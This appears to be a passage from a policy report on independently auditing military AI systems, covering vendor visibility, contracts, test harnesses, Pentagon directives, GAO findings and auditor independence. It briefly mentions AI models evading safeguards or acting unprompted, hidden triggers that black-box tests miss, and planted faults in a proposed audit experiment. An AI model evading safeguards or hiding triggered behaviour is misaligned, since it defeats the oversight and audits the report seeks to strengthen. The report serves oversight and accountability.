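Auditors of a classified system need security clearances, and so does anyone who helps them. Their test software has to run on networks that may have no internet connection. The supplier knows its model best, but it may see very little of how the military uses the model, which would limit the evidence it can provide.

Anthropic was designated a supply-chain risk after it refused to loosen its restrictions on mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, according to Toh and Mullins' *The Pentagon Has a Big Tech Problem* (2026). The Pentagon contended that Anthropic was interfering in how it used the technology in sensitive operations. Anthropic answered in court that the Pentagon can test its models before deploying them, and that once they are deployed, Anthropic has no visibility into them and no "kill switch", according to Axios'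 *Anthropic* (2026). *Anthropic denies it could sabotage AI tools during war* (2026) quotes an Anthropic executive as saying that staff cannot log in to a military system to alter a model. They also cannot read what military users type, and they need approval from the government and its cloud provider to deliver an update.

Anthropic had an interest in saying so, since the case depended on whether it could interfere, but an earlier episode fits the claim. *Pentagon threatens to cut off Anthropic in AI safeguards dispute* (Axios, 2026) reports a senior official's claim that an Anthropic executive had asked Palantir whether US forces used Claude in the raid that captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Anthropic denies discussing specific operations with the Pentagon or its partners. The company either had to ask, as the official's account implies, or didn't ask and presumably had no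 other way to find out. Scientific American raises the question of whether anyone at Anthropic could tell where Claude's analysis ends and targeting begins when it runs inside Palantir's software.

In *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026), OpenAI writes that it supplies its models only through the cloud, runs its own filters on them and has security-cleared staff involved. It expects this to let it "independently verify" that nobody crosses its limits on surveillance, autonomous weapons and other high-stakes automated decisions. If so, OpenAI can see considerably more than Anthropic says it could. But those checks are for forbidden uses, and most wrong targets come from permitted ones. For example, a filter that processes a request to summarise reports about a building may not detect that the building is now a school. OpenAI also sells the model, so its checks would not amount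 to an audit.

Outsiders struggle even to learn what the contracts say. *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (Biddle, 2026) reports that The Intercept had to sue to obtain more than 400 pages, many heavily redacted, of Pentagon contracts with four AI companies. One document asked OpenAI for a model with "minimal refusal rates". In *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (2026), Biddle reports that a government lawyer confirmed it was the signed version, then told him hours later to disregard the confirmation. OpenAI says it was a draft and that it rejected the clause. An auditor with only public records could not tell which limits the model was supposed to observe.

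They also could not say which model was running. In September the Pentagon expected to move all classified work off Anthropic's models by October. Late that month, Toh and Mullins wrote that it was still unclear whether the Pentagon had found an adequate replacement. Anyone comparing error rates before and after the change would first need the date each system switched.

A Senate bill would give the Pentagon, but not outsiders, more information about its AI suppliers. Vincent (2026) reports in *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight* that companies with AI deals worth $100 million or more would have to disclose who can access their model weights, and whether their models have evaded safeguards or acted without prompting. They would have to certify every 90 days that this information was still accurate. They would also have to report national security incidents, such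 as stolen weights, within 72 hours, and serious vulnerabilities or worrying behaviour within seven days. The seven-day rule would probably help auditors most, because a unit could use and replace two or three models between certifications.

### Who owns the evidence

A buyer can also lose access to evidence by signing the wrong contract. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026) examined 13 AI purchases by four US departments. GAO picked the four military purchases from a classified list of more than 200 AI activities, so they may not be typical.

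The Pentagon first funded Maven without well-defined requirements so that it could get the technology quickly. Officials then found that they could not hold vendors to their weekly deliveries because the contracts didn't specify what the vendors owed. They later held a two-day meeting on data rights with lawyers and contracting staff, and said afterward that they needed more training. They have added performance requirements and clearer terms on data ownership to later contracts.

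The clearest cases come from FEMA, the US disaster agency. It bought software that assesses damage from aerial pictures but did not secure certain data rights, so it could not share the model's outputs with other federal and state agencies. An army that did the same might be unable to give its detector's outputs to an outside auditor. For another project, FEMA saved time by using an existing contract, which left it unable to require the vendor to test the software after the purchase. FEMA staff also noticed that the damage model struggled to tell types of dwelling apart, and they expected errors in regions unlike those in its training pictures. They told the vendor but kept no record, so the next office to use the contract may have to rediscover these problems.

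Price can limit access too. The Army rejected proposals to license targeting software for its planned XM-30 combat vehicle at about $300,000 per vehicle per year, or more than $500 million a year for the fleet. At such prices, a force would also hesitate to license spare copies for auditors to test.

These cases suggest that a contract should give the buyer the right to share outputs and logs with an auditor, test the system after delivery, see a description of the training data, and keep an old version for comparison. A vendor will probably charge less for these rights if the buyer asks for them before signing, while the vendor is still competing for the work.

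GAO found that none of the four departments systematically collected such lessons. All four, including the Department of Defense, agreed to start.

### Partial remedies

Giving more outsiders security clearances is the most direct way to get auditors access to secret material. *DIU moves to prototype new contract model that will fast-track security clearances* (Vincent, 2026) reports that DIU plans to try a contract that speeds up clearances for startups. The plan is meant for companies that sell to the Pentagon, but a similar route could serve auditors. A cleared auditor can read the logs and question the staff. The public would still have to take the auditor's word for the result, so it matters who appoints the auditor.

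The government can also test models it cannot inspect. In March 2026 DIU and the office that oversees US intelligence agencies asked industry for an "evaluation harness", a program that gives any vendor's AI the same tasks and scores the answers. DefenseScoop's *Pentagon, IC want industry to provide an 'evaluation harness'* (2026) reports that the harness must work on classified and disconnected networks, simulate failing communications and attack the models automatically. *Pentagon seeks system to ensure AI models work as planned* (Peck, 2026) adds that it should audit agents safely and compare people working alone, AI working alone, and the two together.

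Such a harness could test every new model within days of its release, which no team of auditors can do by hand. It would detect when a replacement model makes more mistakes than the old one on the same tasks. But it would connect to each model through an interface, so it would have the weaknesses of black-box testing, including a low chance of finding a hidden trigger. It would also need realistic tasks with known answers, and it couldn't detect that a unit approves every recommendation without reading it.

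The tests have to stay secret from vendors. Under White House guidance cited by GAO, agencies are to use test data that the vendor cannot see and that resemble the data in real use. *Position* (2025), a paper on outside evaluation of proprietary AI, describes the problem as one of mutual privacy, since the owner wants to hide the model from the evaluator, who wants to hide the tests from the owner. Sealed computing hardware, which runs the tests on the model and releases only the scores, may eventually satisfy both. Brundage and colleagues report a trial with Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute, so far only on small systems that are not in serious use.

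Armed forces could also publish how they audit and keep the results secret. *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform* (Kelley, 2026) describes a comparable approach, a public testing programme that grades models on data NIST keeps private. An army could release its definition of an error, its sample size, how the checkers established the truth, and the share of cases they could not resolve. If Israel had published these for the reported check on Lavender, readers would know whether a police officer counted as a correct identification, though not whether the 90 percent figure was true. An auditor could at least publish a hash of the full report on the day of signing, so that anyone could confirm it was unaltered if it became public years later.

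### The risk of letting auditors in

An audit gathers in one place much of what an enemy would want. With the weights, an enemy could search for a paint pattern that hides its tanks. With the audit report on the detector, it could send farm trucks across the snow so that the army wastes drones on them. The danger of theft is real, since Brundage and colleagues note that thieves have already stolen research secrets from at least two leading AI companies.

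Casper and colleagues reply that auditors can study a model closely without taking a copy. An interface can let them run any calculation on the weights but not download them. They can also work in a guarded room, under contracts that penalize leaks. Brundage and colleagues suggest splitting an audit so that no one person sees everything. These measures protect the weights better than the findings, because someone who learns of a paint pattern that hides tanks can use it without ever having seen the model.

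Some kinds of access are riskier than others. Letting a few more cleared people read logs that the military already holds adds little danger. A drone carrying a detector may crash behind enemy lines, so an army should assume that the enemy will eventually get a copy of the model. Refusing auditors access to it therefore protects very little. Secrecy makes most sense for the weights of the most advanced language models, which stay in guarded data centres and would be valuable to any rival.

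Investigators of the best-known cases, the Patriot shootings, the Lavender check and the Minab strike, needed those weights less than records, definitions and people who would talk. If an armed force will open only part of a system to auditors, the logs and the staff are probably the best place to start. When someone refuses access, Brundage and colleagues want the auditor to draw an adverse conclusion unless there is a good reason for the refusal. In a military audit, there will often be a good reason, and the auditor should then list the question as unresolved rather than passed.

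### Comparing audits at different depths

An armed force could run an experiment to measure how much each kind of access helps auditors. Engineers would build 60 versions of a targeting system and plant one fault in each of 50: an outdated record, a gap in the training pictures, a hidden trigger, an undeclared change of model, or a team of reviewers with orders to approve everything. The other ten would have no planted fault, to show which auditors raise false alarms. Separate teams of auditors would then have the same number of days to look for faults, with queries only, with logs added, with training data added, or with full access. Meanwhile, security staff would try to smuggle the model weights and the audit findings out of each set-up.

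If the teams with logs found nearly every fault except the triggers, most audits could proceed without the weights, and the security objection would matter much less. If they missed many other faults that the teams with full access found, armed forces would have to give auditors the weights or keep such models away from decisions about force. The results from the teams limited to queries would be useful immediately, because they would indicate which faults a harness like the one the Pentagon requested is likely to miss.

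## The standards audits apply

Auditors with every log and a copy of the model can establish that 18 of the 50 bounding boxes a detector drew over snow were wrong, but they need a rule written beforehand to call that a failure. Much of the official guidance on military AI consists of adjectives such as "reliable", "traceable" and "governable". A contractor and an infantry officer can both agree that a system should be "reliable" while having very different error rates in mind.

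### From an adjective to a criterion

An auditor can apply a criterion if it has five parts: a measure, a threshold, conditions of use, an expiry date and a required response. Leaving one out can cause harm. The US Army's 1991 warning to Patriot crews about "very long run times" had a measure but no threshold, and the reported alerts about old intelligence before the Minab strike apparently didn't require anyone to respond.

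Suppose the contract for the army's vehicle detector states only that "the system shall be reliable". The commander, the contractor and the auditor could replace that sentence with this:

| Part | Criterion for the detector |
|---|---|
| Measure | The number of boxes without a military vehicle, in a random sample of 300 boxes from 300 different flights. A box that the checkers can't resolve counts as wrong |
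| Threshold | At most 8 wrong boxes |
| Conditions of use | The current software version and camera, by day, over bare ground, below 1,500 metres |
| Expiry date | 90 days after the audit, or sooner if the software, the camera or the list of target vehicles changes |
| Required response | If the detector fails or the finding expires, the brigade's operations officer restricts it within 24 hours to cases that a thermal camera confirms |

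A second criterion would cover missed vehicles in the same way.

The commander wants at most 5 percent of boxes to be wrong. The army allows only 8 wrong boxes out of 300 so that a pass is good evidence that the detector's true error rate is below 5 percent. A detector that is wrong 5 percent of the time passes only about 3 percent of the audits. If the limit were 15, which is 5 percent of 300, a detector that is wrong 6 percent of the time would still pass more than a quarter of them. The drawback of the lower limit is that acceptable detectors often fail. One that is wrong 4 percent of the time passes only 15 percent of the audits, and the contractor has to get the rate down to 2 percent to pass 85 percent of them.

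Allowing 15 wrong boxes would be sensible if each one only wastes a minute of an analyst's time, but 8 may be too many if a box can lead to a strike. A contract that specifies only "5 percent" leaves the choice between these limits to whoever interprets the results, when both sides already know which reading favors them.

Collecting the sample also takes time. At ten flights a day, an army needs 30 days to collect boxes from 300 flights, which is all the time the Pentagon allows for fielding a new model. An army that replaces its models that often would have to collect the sample while the new version runs silently alongside the old one, or accept a smaller sample and a weaker conclusion.

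### What Directive 3000.09 requires after fielding

The US directive on autonomy in weapons, number 3000.09, sets unusually detailed duties for the period after a weapon enters service. Under the Department of Defense's 2023 text:

1. The service that owns the weapon collects data on it, as the Pentagon's director of operational testing instructs, and tests every later change to make sure that critical safety features still work.
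2. The service also provides monitoring to detect when a change in the weapon's design or surroundings calls for more testing.
3. Lawyers review modifications as well as new weapons.
4. An autonomous weapon that needed senior approval goes back to senior officials if its algorithms, missions, environments, targets or expected enemy countermeasures become substantially different from what they approved.

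Before such a weapon is fielded, the three officials who approve it must verify that a monitoring regime covers changes in its surroundings, its data and its use. They must also verify that engineers have demonstrated they can reprogram it fast enough to correct unintended behaviour.

These rules contain general measures, conditions of use and some required responses, but no numerical thresholds. The directive makes an under secretary responsible for overseeing "minimum thresholds of risk and reliability" without giving any. Approvals have no expiry date, so they last until somebody decides that the weapon has changed substantially, a word the directive doesn't define. If a contractor retrains a weapon's target recognition on winter pictures, its behaviour may change a great deal while its code stays the same, and officials could reasonably disagree about whether it needs a new review. The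 decision would be harder still for an AI agent that changes through its own memory, because nobody has modified it.

The directive doesn't cover unarmed drones, cyber operations, mines or any autonomous system that isn't a weapon system. It therefore wouldn't cover the army's detector if the drone is unarmed, and it probably wouldn't cover software like Maven when it recommends targets to a headquarters. Operator-supervised weapons that defend bases or crewed vehicles against sudden attacks are exempt from the senior review. That exemption would probably apply to Patriot. These weapons must still be tested and monitored, but no senior official has to confirm before they are fielded that the monitoring exists. The Deputy Secretary of Defense can also waive the senior review for other weapons when there is an urgent military need.

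Some of the directive's central terms are hard to audit. Weapons must allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", and the US mission to the United Nations explained in 2016 that the phrase was deliberately vague because the right level depends on the situation. That is a fair reason not to set one level for every weapon, but a weaker reason to leave the level unspecified in the orders for a particular weapon. A commander could require, for example, that an officer see a live picture of each target before approving it.

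Just Security describes a case in which an auditor could not tell whether a weapon had stayed within its limits. A brigade sends a swarm of drones to attack a formation of tanks that a reconnaissance aircraft found 20 minutes earlier. By the time the drones arrive, the tanks have scattered for cover. The formation counts as a "specific target group", which a semi-autonomous weapon may attack, but the directive leaves unclear whether the drones may now hunt for its members one by one. If they hit a tank from another unit, someone would have to decide what the operator had authorised before the auditor could judge the strike.

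### The overdue revision

In June 2026 the White House ordered the Secretary of War to update the directive within 90 days, by early September, and to review it annually. Just Security still described the update as pending in late July, and no published revision had been found by early December. The department may have a draft or a classified text, but until a new version appears, auditors have only the 2023 text.

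A yearly review would help keep the rules current, but it applies to the directive, and an approval for a particular weapon would still have no expiry date unless the revision adds one. Just Security would also like the new text to cover AI agents that plan and carry out several steps, since it is unclear where they fit in the present categories. The same White House memorandum rescinds President Biden's October 2024 memorandum on AI in national security and orders a new governance policy for AI in national security systems, according to *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI and Streamline Procurement*, an analysis by the law firm Crowell & Moring.

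Congress may set firmer rules. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) describes the annual defence bill that the Senate Armed Services Committee finished drafting on 10 June. The draft would write the directive's senior review into law, so that the Pentagon's Barrier Removal Board could not override it, and specify criteria for testing. It would also require systems to record the data and logic behind each target selection, and create a repository of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. Near misses are especially useful to auditors because they can learn from them without anyone having died.

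The draft would have the Pentagon's operational test office ensure that the weapons work against realistic enemies. The Pentagon has asked Congress to cut that office's budget by two-thirds, so it could have a much smaller staff to carry out a larger legal duty.

### Guidance and promises

Several other American documents apply to software that the directive leaves out. Manual 5000.101, which the Pentagon issued in December 2024, covers operational and live-fire tests of AI-enabled and autonomous systems. Under the manual, testing continues as the system changes, and each programme sets its own numbers in its test plan. The Responsible AI Toolkit, which the Pentagon's chief digital and AI office released in 2023, takes a project team through a series of assessments that ends with continuous monitoring. The toolkit is guidance, so teams are not required to follow it.

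GAO published an AI accountability framework for federal agencies in 2021. Auditors wrote it, so it is organised around questions that an auditor can ask and answer from documents. It covers governance, data, performance and monitoring. Under monitoring, an agency should decide how much drift it will accept, and record what the monitoring finds and how the agency responded. This guidance comes close to covering the five parts of a criterion, although the agency still has to choose the threshold.

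Britain's JSP 936, a Ministry of Defence directive on "dependable" AI from November 2024, binds the whole ministry and covers much more than weapons. It makes named senior officers responsible for AI in their organisations, so an auditor would know whom to ask. It also requires teams to manage safety and ethical risks throughout a system's life, but each project still has to set its own acceptable error rate.

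NATO adopted six principles for responsible use of AI in 2021 and set up a review board for data and AI the following year. In early 2023 the board started work on a certification standard that would let governments and companies check projects against the principles. A shared certificate could spare an ally from repeating another's tests, but it would have to specify the software version and the test conditions, because a detector certified over German fields may not work in Finnish snow.

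By late 2024, 58 states had endorsed the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, which the United States launched in 2023. They promise to test military AI within well-defined uses and throughout its life. For systems that keep learning, they promise to check, for example by monitoring, that critical safety features have not deteriorated. The declaration isn't legally binding, and nobody checks whether the states keep their promises.

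| Document | Main duty after fielding | What an auditor would have to find elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Directive 3000.09 | Monitor, retest changes, return to senior review after a substantial change | A threshold and an expiry date |
| Manual 5000.101 | Continue operational testing as the system changes | The numbers in the programme's own test plan |
| Responsible AI Toolkit | Monitor continuously | A duty to use the toolkit |
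| GAO framework | Set acceptable drift, monitor it, record corrections | The acceptable amount of drift |
| JSP 936 | Manage risks throughout the system's life, under a named officer | A threshold for the particular system |
| Political Declaration | Test throughout the system's life, monitor learning systems | Almost everything except the aim |

Leaving the numbers open is partly right, because no single error rate could suit both a jammer against roadside bombs and a program that ranks buildings for attack. But the documents could all require that a number be written down before a system is fielded, along with a date and the name of the person who must act.

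### China, Russia and Israel

China and Russia had not joined the declaration by late 2024. Their best-known public texts on the subject are diplomatic papers that an auditor could not use to pass or fail a system. In a 2022 paper for the UN talks on autonomous weapons, China proposed banning only weapons that combine five features, including the impossibility of stopping them once they start and the ability to learn beyond what people expect. Few weapons that anyone would want to build would meet this definition, and the proposal contains no rule for checking a permitted weapon in service. In 2023, Russia informed the same talks of a defence ministry concept for weapons that use AI, which commits the armed forces in general terms to human control and the law of war.

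Israel's public statements are more specific about procedure, but the army has not published the directives that it says require independent verification of each target. There is also no published limit to compare with the 90 percent accuracy reported for Lavender. All three countries may have strict internal test standards, as armed forces usually do for their equipment, but outsiders can't tell whether these standards cover drift or how often anyone applies them.

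### No standard trigger for drift

Military buyers often meet these rules through an acquisition procedure. The main American procedure for software, the Software Acquisition Pathway, lets a programme deliver software in frequent small releases. Lugo and Davis (2026), in *Is US Defense Acquisition Ready to Acquire AI-Enabled Capabilities?*, tested whether a programme office could learn from the pathway's paperwork what to do about AI.

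They invented two programmes. One combines camera images, radar and intercepted signals to recommend targets. The other, for comparison, plans fuel-efficient flights with conventional software. One analyst took both through the planning phase and checked which official documents would apply at each step. The analyst then graded the guidance for the targeting system as explicit, partial or absent:

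| Concern | Grade | What the guidance lacks |
|---|---|---|
| Testing | Explicit | Little, if the office finds the supplementary AI guidance |
| Data and data rights | Partial | Minimum standards for the origin, labelling and versions of training data |
| Security and traceability | Partial | A record linking each release to its data, model weights and settings |
| Management in service | Partial | Criteria for detecting drift, retraining and renewed approval |
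| Human oversight | Partial | A fixed point at which someone checks that people can override the system |

For AI already in service, a White House memorandum on buying AI supports contract terms for continued testing, test data that the agency controls, and performance standards that each new version must meet. But none of the documents specify how to recognise a shift in the data or how far performance must fall before someone retrains the model. Lugo and Davis fear that a team will therefore treat a new model like any other software update and skip the checks that a change in behaviour calls for. The flight planner did not have this problem because its calculations stay the same until a programmer changes them.

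A well-informed office can fill the gap by writing triggers into its plans, but the government has to know to ask for them. If it doesn't, the contractor will probably define what counts as drift, and so decide when its own product has failed. Lugo and Davis suggest requiring every AI programme's support plan to state what triggers retraining, a return to the previous version, or a new approval.

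The analysis covers written plans for an imaginary system. Lugo and Davis acknowledge that the grades are one person's judgement, and a second analyst might have graded some concerns differently. Their November 2025 list of documents leaves out Manual 5000.101, which would probably strengthen the guidance on testing more than that on retraining. Nobody has yet compared the grades with what real programme offices write into their contracts.

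### Repeating the legal review

An older check is the legal review required by Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty on the law of war. Parties that study, develop, acquire or adopt a new weapon, means or method of warfare must determine whether its use would be unlawful in some or all circumstances. Britain, China and Russia are parties. The United States and Israel are not, but US policy requires legal reviews, and Directive 3000.09 extends them to modifications.

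One legal review can be enough for a weapon whose effects stay the same, such as a bullet that wounds people in the same way ten years later. For a weapon that uses machine learning, the lawyers' judgment depends on how well the weapon tells soldiers from civilians. That can change with the season or the next update, so the weapon may no longer perform as it did when they approved it.

A proposal known as Iterative Assessment would repeat the review as the system and its use change. The argument is that the reason for not fielding a weapon that can't distinguish lawful targets also applies when a fielded weapon loses that ability. One objection is that the treaty requires a review of a "new" weapon, and states can dispute whether a retrained model is new. Another is that reviews take time. If lawyers need three months for each review and the contractor delivers a new model every month, the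 troops will have replaced each version before its review is finished.

Lawyers could reduce the work by stating the facts their approval depends on. For an anti-tank drone, these might be an error rate below a stated limit, use outside towns, and a particular list of vehicles. Auditors would check those facts on each new version, which takes days if much of the testing is automatic. The lawyers would reopen the review only if one of the facts no longer held. This would also give auditors a threshold that somebody has justified.

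Article 36 of Additional Protocol I may not cover decision-support software, because states disagree about whether a program that ranks targets for a human staff is a "means or method of warfare". If it isn't, the article doesn't require a review, even if the program influences more attacks than any single weapon. A state can still choose to review it, and a wrong target list is dangerous enough to justify the effort. An Article 36 review also assesses a weapon in general, so the commander still has to judge each attack.

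### How far the Pentagon applies its own guidance

GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (14 October 2026) examines how the Pentagon has carried out its Responsible AI policy since 2021. Auditors surveyed ten parts of the department, including all the main services, and asked each about one use of AI. Eisner (2026), in *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows*, notes that the ten uses included target recognition and a project to counter camouflage.

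EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026) gives the main results:

| Question about the selected use | Answers |
|---|---|
| Did any requirement match the department's Responsible AI tenets? | Four said none did |
| Will the system's outputs receive continuous monitoring after deployment? | Seven said yes, three did not know |
| Has the office identified operational risks? | Six said yes, four said no |
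| Has the organisation set up an oversight body in its guidance, or begun to? | Nine of ten had |

The first result needs careful interpretation because the six tenets mostly concern how the department organises its work. They date from 2021, are separate from the department's five ethical principles, and cover matters such as governance, troops' trust, requirements and the workforce. A program with no requirement matching the tenets could still have a strict accuracy limit in its contract under another name.

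The answers about monitoring are more worrying. Somebody else in those three organisations may know whether monitoring is planned, but if the office responsible for a system doesn't know, it is unlikely to be waiting for the results. The seven positive answers describe plans, and GAO's question did not establish whether anyone had chosen a threshold.

GAO warns that the sample can't show how common these gaps are. The department had counted 378 AI uses by February 2026, and officials thought the real number was higher. Even if GAO had drawn its ten cases at random, a result of four out of ten would be consistent with a true share of about 12 to 74 percent. The survey also ended in August 2025, five months before Hegseth's strategy put more weight on speed, and the situation may have worsened or improved since then.

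The department's own records cover all 64 lines of effort in its 2022 plan for Responsible AI. In April 2026, 29 of them, or 45 percent, were still unfinished. Some may be trivial, so the count is a rough measure. The council that coordinates the work did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025 and still had no charter. Oliverio (2026), in *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions*, reports that the responsible office had filled three of its ten authorised posts by February 2026. Officials doubted they would fill the others during a reorganisation. The Pentagon has agreed to GAO's recommendations to write a charter for the council and address the staff shortage.

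According to Bot Mutiny's *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026), a summary on a little-known website, the Marine Corps told GAO in the survey that Responsible AI tools were not available in the classified environment. A team working on classified targeting software therefore couldn't use them where the software runs. The Air Force reported that it lacked enough information about the data, algorithms or characteristics of its industry partners' proprietary models. An auditor can't apply a criterion about training data if the contract doesn't let anyone see the data.

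The meaning of "Responsible AI" has also changed. The January 2026 strategy defines it as using models "free from usage policy constraints" that may limit lawful military uses. This definition concerns what a vendor may forbid and has little to do with how often a model is wrong. An auditor who certifies that a system complies with Responsible AI should therefore state which year's definition they used.

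### Testing whether written criteria matter

GAO counted requirements, committees and posts. It did not measure whether systems with more of them cause fewer unintended actions, and no one else has published such a measurement. A simple comparison of systems with more and fewer requirements could even make strict rules appear to cause errors, because commanders tend to write the strictest criteria for the most dangerous systems, and a unit with good records will find more of its own errors.

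The Pentagon has enough AI uses to run a fair trial. It could choose 80 similar ones, randomly assign half of them criteria with all five parts, and keep the other half under today's guidance. Some months later, testers would plant a comparable fault in each, such as a batch of outdated records or an undeclared change of model, with safeguards to stop anyone from acting on the faulty results. They would count how many units restricted the system within a week. If 30 percent did so under today's guidance and 60 percent with the full criteria, a trial of this size would have about an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference.

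Testers should also count the days useful systems stood idle because of a false alarm or an expired finding, since Hegseth's strategy is meant to avoid such delays. If the units with full criteria reacted much sooner and lost only a few days, it would be worth quickly adding the numbers missing from Directive 3000.09. If both groups reacted equally slowly, more detailed rules would probably achieve little until somebody had the staff and authority to enforce them.

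## Who can audit independently

If a system fails an audit, its supplier may lose a contract, a programme manager may miss a promotion, or a commander may lose a system that works most of the time. People with that much at stake may soften or withhold the result. The unit that had developed Lavender carried out the reported check on it. Even an independent investigator is of little use if the people under investigation control the report. Lawmakers say that US Central Command held on to the Minab inquiry's first report, although an outside officer had led the inquiry.

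### Four tests

American government auditors follow GAO's *Government Auditing Standards* (2024), known as the Yellow Book, which requires two kinds of independence. Independence of mind means that nothing sways the auditor's judgement. Independence in appearance means that a reasonable, informed outsider would have no reason to doubt the auditor's impartiality. Auditors must look for threats to either kind, such as a financial interest in the result, a long friendship with the people they are auditing, or having to review their own earlier work. GAO asks its own staff to confirm their independence every two weeks, according to its *Updating Government Auditing Standards*.

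The standards also cover the auditor's place in government, since an honest auditor may have a boss who doesn't want bad news. Most of that guidance comes down to four questions:

1. Who appoints the auditor, and who can dismiss them?
2. Who pays?
3. To whom does the auditor report?
4. Who can suppress the finding, whether by blocking the audit, editing the report or keeping it secret?

The answers for eight possible auditors, using American bodies as examples, look roughly like this:

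| Auditor | Who appoints | Who pays | Who gets the report | Who can suppress it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supplier | Its managers | The supplier | The supplier, then the buyer | The supplier |
| Programme office | Senior acquisition officials | The programme | Senior acquisition officials | The programme manager |
| Operating unit | The commander | The unit | The commander | The commander |
| Separate test office | The President, with the Senate's consent | The Pentagon, from money Congress votes | The Secretary and Congress | The Secretary, indirectly, through staff and money |
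| Inspector general | The President, with the Senate's consent | Its own line in the budget | The Secretary and Congress | The Secretary, on security grounds and with notice to Congress |
| Legislature's auditor (GAO) | The President, with the Senate's consent, after a commission of Congress suggests names | Congress | Congress, and usually the public | The Pentagon, in part, by withholding access or classifying details |
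| Hired firm | The client | The client | The client | The client, unless the contract forbids it |
| Allied government | Its ministers | Its taxpayers | Its ministers | Either government, to protect the alliance |

The supplier, the programme office and the unit fail all four tests. Their checks are still useful and probably find most faults, but they should not count as audits.

Inspectors general have less protection in practice than on paper. In January 2025, President Trump dismissed the Pentagon's inspector general and more than a dozen others without giving Congress the 30 days' notice that the law requires. The head of GAO has more protection, because he or she serves a single 15-year term and only Congress can remove them. GAO's 1981 report on NORAD's false alarms and its 1992 report on the Patriot's clock were technical, critical and public, so a legislature's auditor can evidently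 examine a weapon system in depth. Both reports came after the failures they examined, including the Patriot failure that led to soldiers' deaths at Dhahran.

Allies can be useful auditors because they may disclose more than the military that operates the system. Britain, for example, published a longer list of causes for the Tornado shootdown than Central Command did. But Britain had lost two airmen, and an ally that has lost no one has less reason to embarrass a partner.

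### The pollution auditors of Gujarat

No one has run an experiment on independence in military auditing. The best evidence comes from factories in western India. The state of Gujarat requires its more polluting plants to have private auditors measure their emissions and report to the state regulator, and each plant used to choose its auditor and pay the fee. In 2013 Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, in *Truth-telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, reported a two-year trial with 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat. They picked 233 plants at random and changed four things:

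1. Each plant got an auditor at random and couldn't pick a lenient one.
2. A central fund paid a fixed fee, high enough to cover the cost of real measurements.
3. Engineers re-measured a random fifth of the auditors' readings.
4. In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were accurate.

The other 240 plants stayed under the old system, and the engineers took readings there for comparison. Their auditors reported that 7 percent of plants exceeded the limit for particles in smoke, but the true figure was 59 percent. A suspicious number of the reported readings were just below the limit.

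Under the new system, auditors were 80 percent less likely to pass a reading that was really over the limit. The plants' emissions also fell by 0.21 standard deviations, enough to move a plant from the middle of the range to about 42nd out of 100, counting from the cleanest. Most of the drop came from the worst polluters. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once and were more truthful under the new one, so the cause was probably the incentives rather than the auditors' character.

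A little algebra helps to see why the changes worked. Suppose an auditor gains B from a false pass, such as next year's contract, and loses L if someone exposes it. Someone re-checks a share q of the audits, and a re-check exposes a false pass with probability d. Lying doesn't pay if

q × d × L > B.

If q is 0.2 and d is 0.9, the loss must be at least 5.6 times the gain. Random assignment and central payment reduce B because the plant can no longer reward a friendly auditor, and q comes from the re-checks. The trial introduced these changes together, so we can't tell from it how much each one contributed.

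In a war, this applies well to audits of a detector that watches roads, because a second team can relabel the same frames within days, but poorly to audits of a list of suspected militants. If investigators can establish the truth in only three cases out of ten, d falls to 0.3 and the loss has to be about 17 times the gain. Few firms have both the clearances and the skill to audit military AI, and drawing at random from two firms gives little protection.

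Gujarat's regulator was separate from the factories and could punish them, which is presumably why the worst polluters cleaned up. In most countries, one ministry buys the weapons, uses them, classifies the evidence and decides whether anything happens after a bad audit, and re-checking the audits can't change that.

### The Pentagon's test office

The closest American equivalent to that regulator is the Office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E). The armed services run most field tests themselves. DOT&E reviews their plans, can send observers, and writes its own evaluation. Congress created it in 1983, after scandals over weapons such as the M16 rifle, which malfunctioned in Vietnam.

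The office's legal position is strong in most respects. Under Title 10 (Armed Forces) of the U.S. Code, the President must choose a civilian director without regard to party and must give both houses of Congress the reasons for any removal. The director is independent of the officials who buy weapons, has access to any department record the work requires, and may report views directly to the Secretary without anyone's approval. The director must also send Congress a report every year, including an unclassified version.

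The Yellow Book doesn't bind a test office, but it lists the legal protections that an audit office inside government should have, including sole authority over hiring and dismissing its own staff. DOT&E's law called for "sufficient" staff but didn't give the director the power to insist on them. A Secretary who can't edit the office's findings can therefore still prevent them by keeping it short of staff.

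On 27 May 2025 Hegseth ordered the Pentagon's operational testing office cut from 94 people to 30 civilians, 15 military staff and one senior leader, according to Military Times' *Hegseth directs reorg of Pentagon testing office, appoints new leader* (2025). He also ended its contractor support. The Department of Defense's *Reorganization of the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation* (2025) cites an internal review that found "redundant, non-essential, non-statutory functions" that slowed the delivery of weapons. Hegseth expected to save $300 million a year, according to Bloomberg Government's *Hegseth Cuts Staff at Pentagon’s Independent Test Office* (2025).

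Some of the posts came back. The figures in GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) cover civilian posts that the office was allowed to fill:

| Authorised civilian posts | May 2025 | June 2025 | January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Land warfare | 19 | 4 | 5 |
| Space and strategic warfare | 14 | 3 | 9 |
| Whole office | 89 | 30 | 45 |

The office also cut the list of programmes it oversees, from 265 in 2024 to 173 in 2025. There were 3 programmes for each civilian post before the staff cuts, almost 6 just after them, and a little under 4 by January. That average overstates the recovery in land warfare, which regained only one of the 15 posts it lost. GAO found several reasons for the shorter list, so the staff cuts don't fully explain it.

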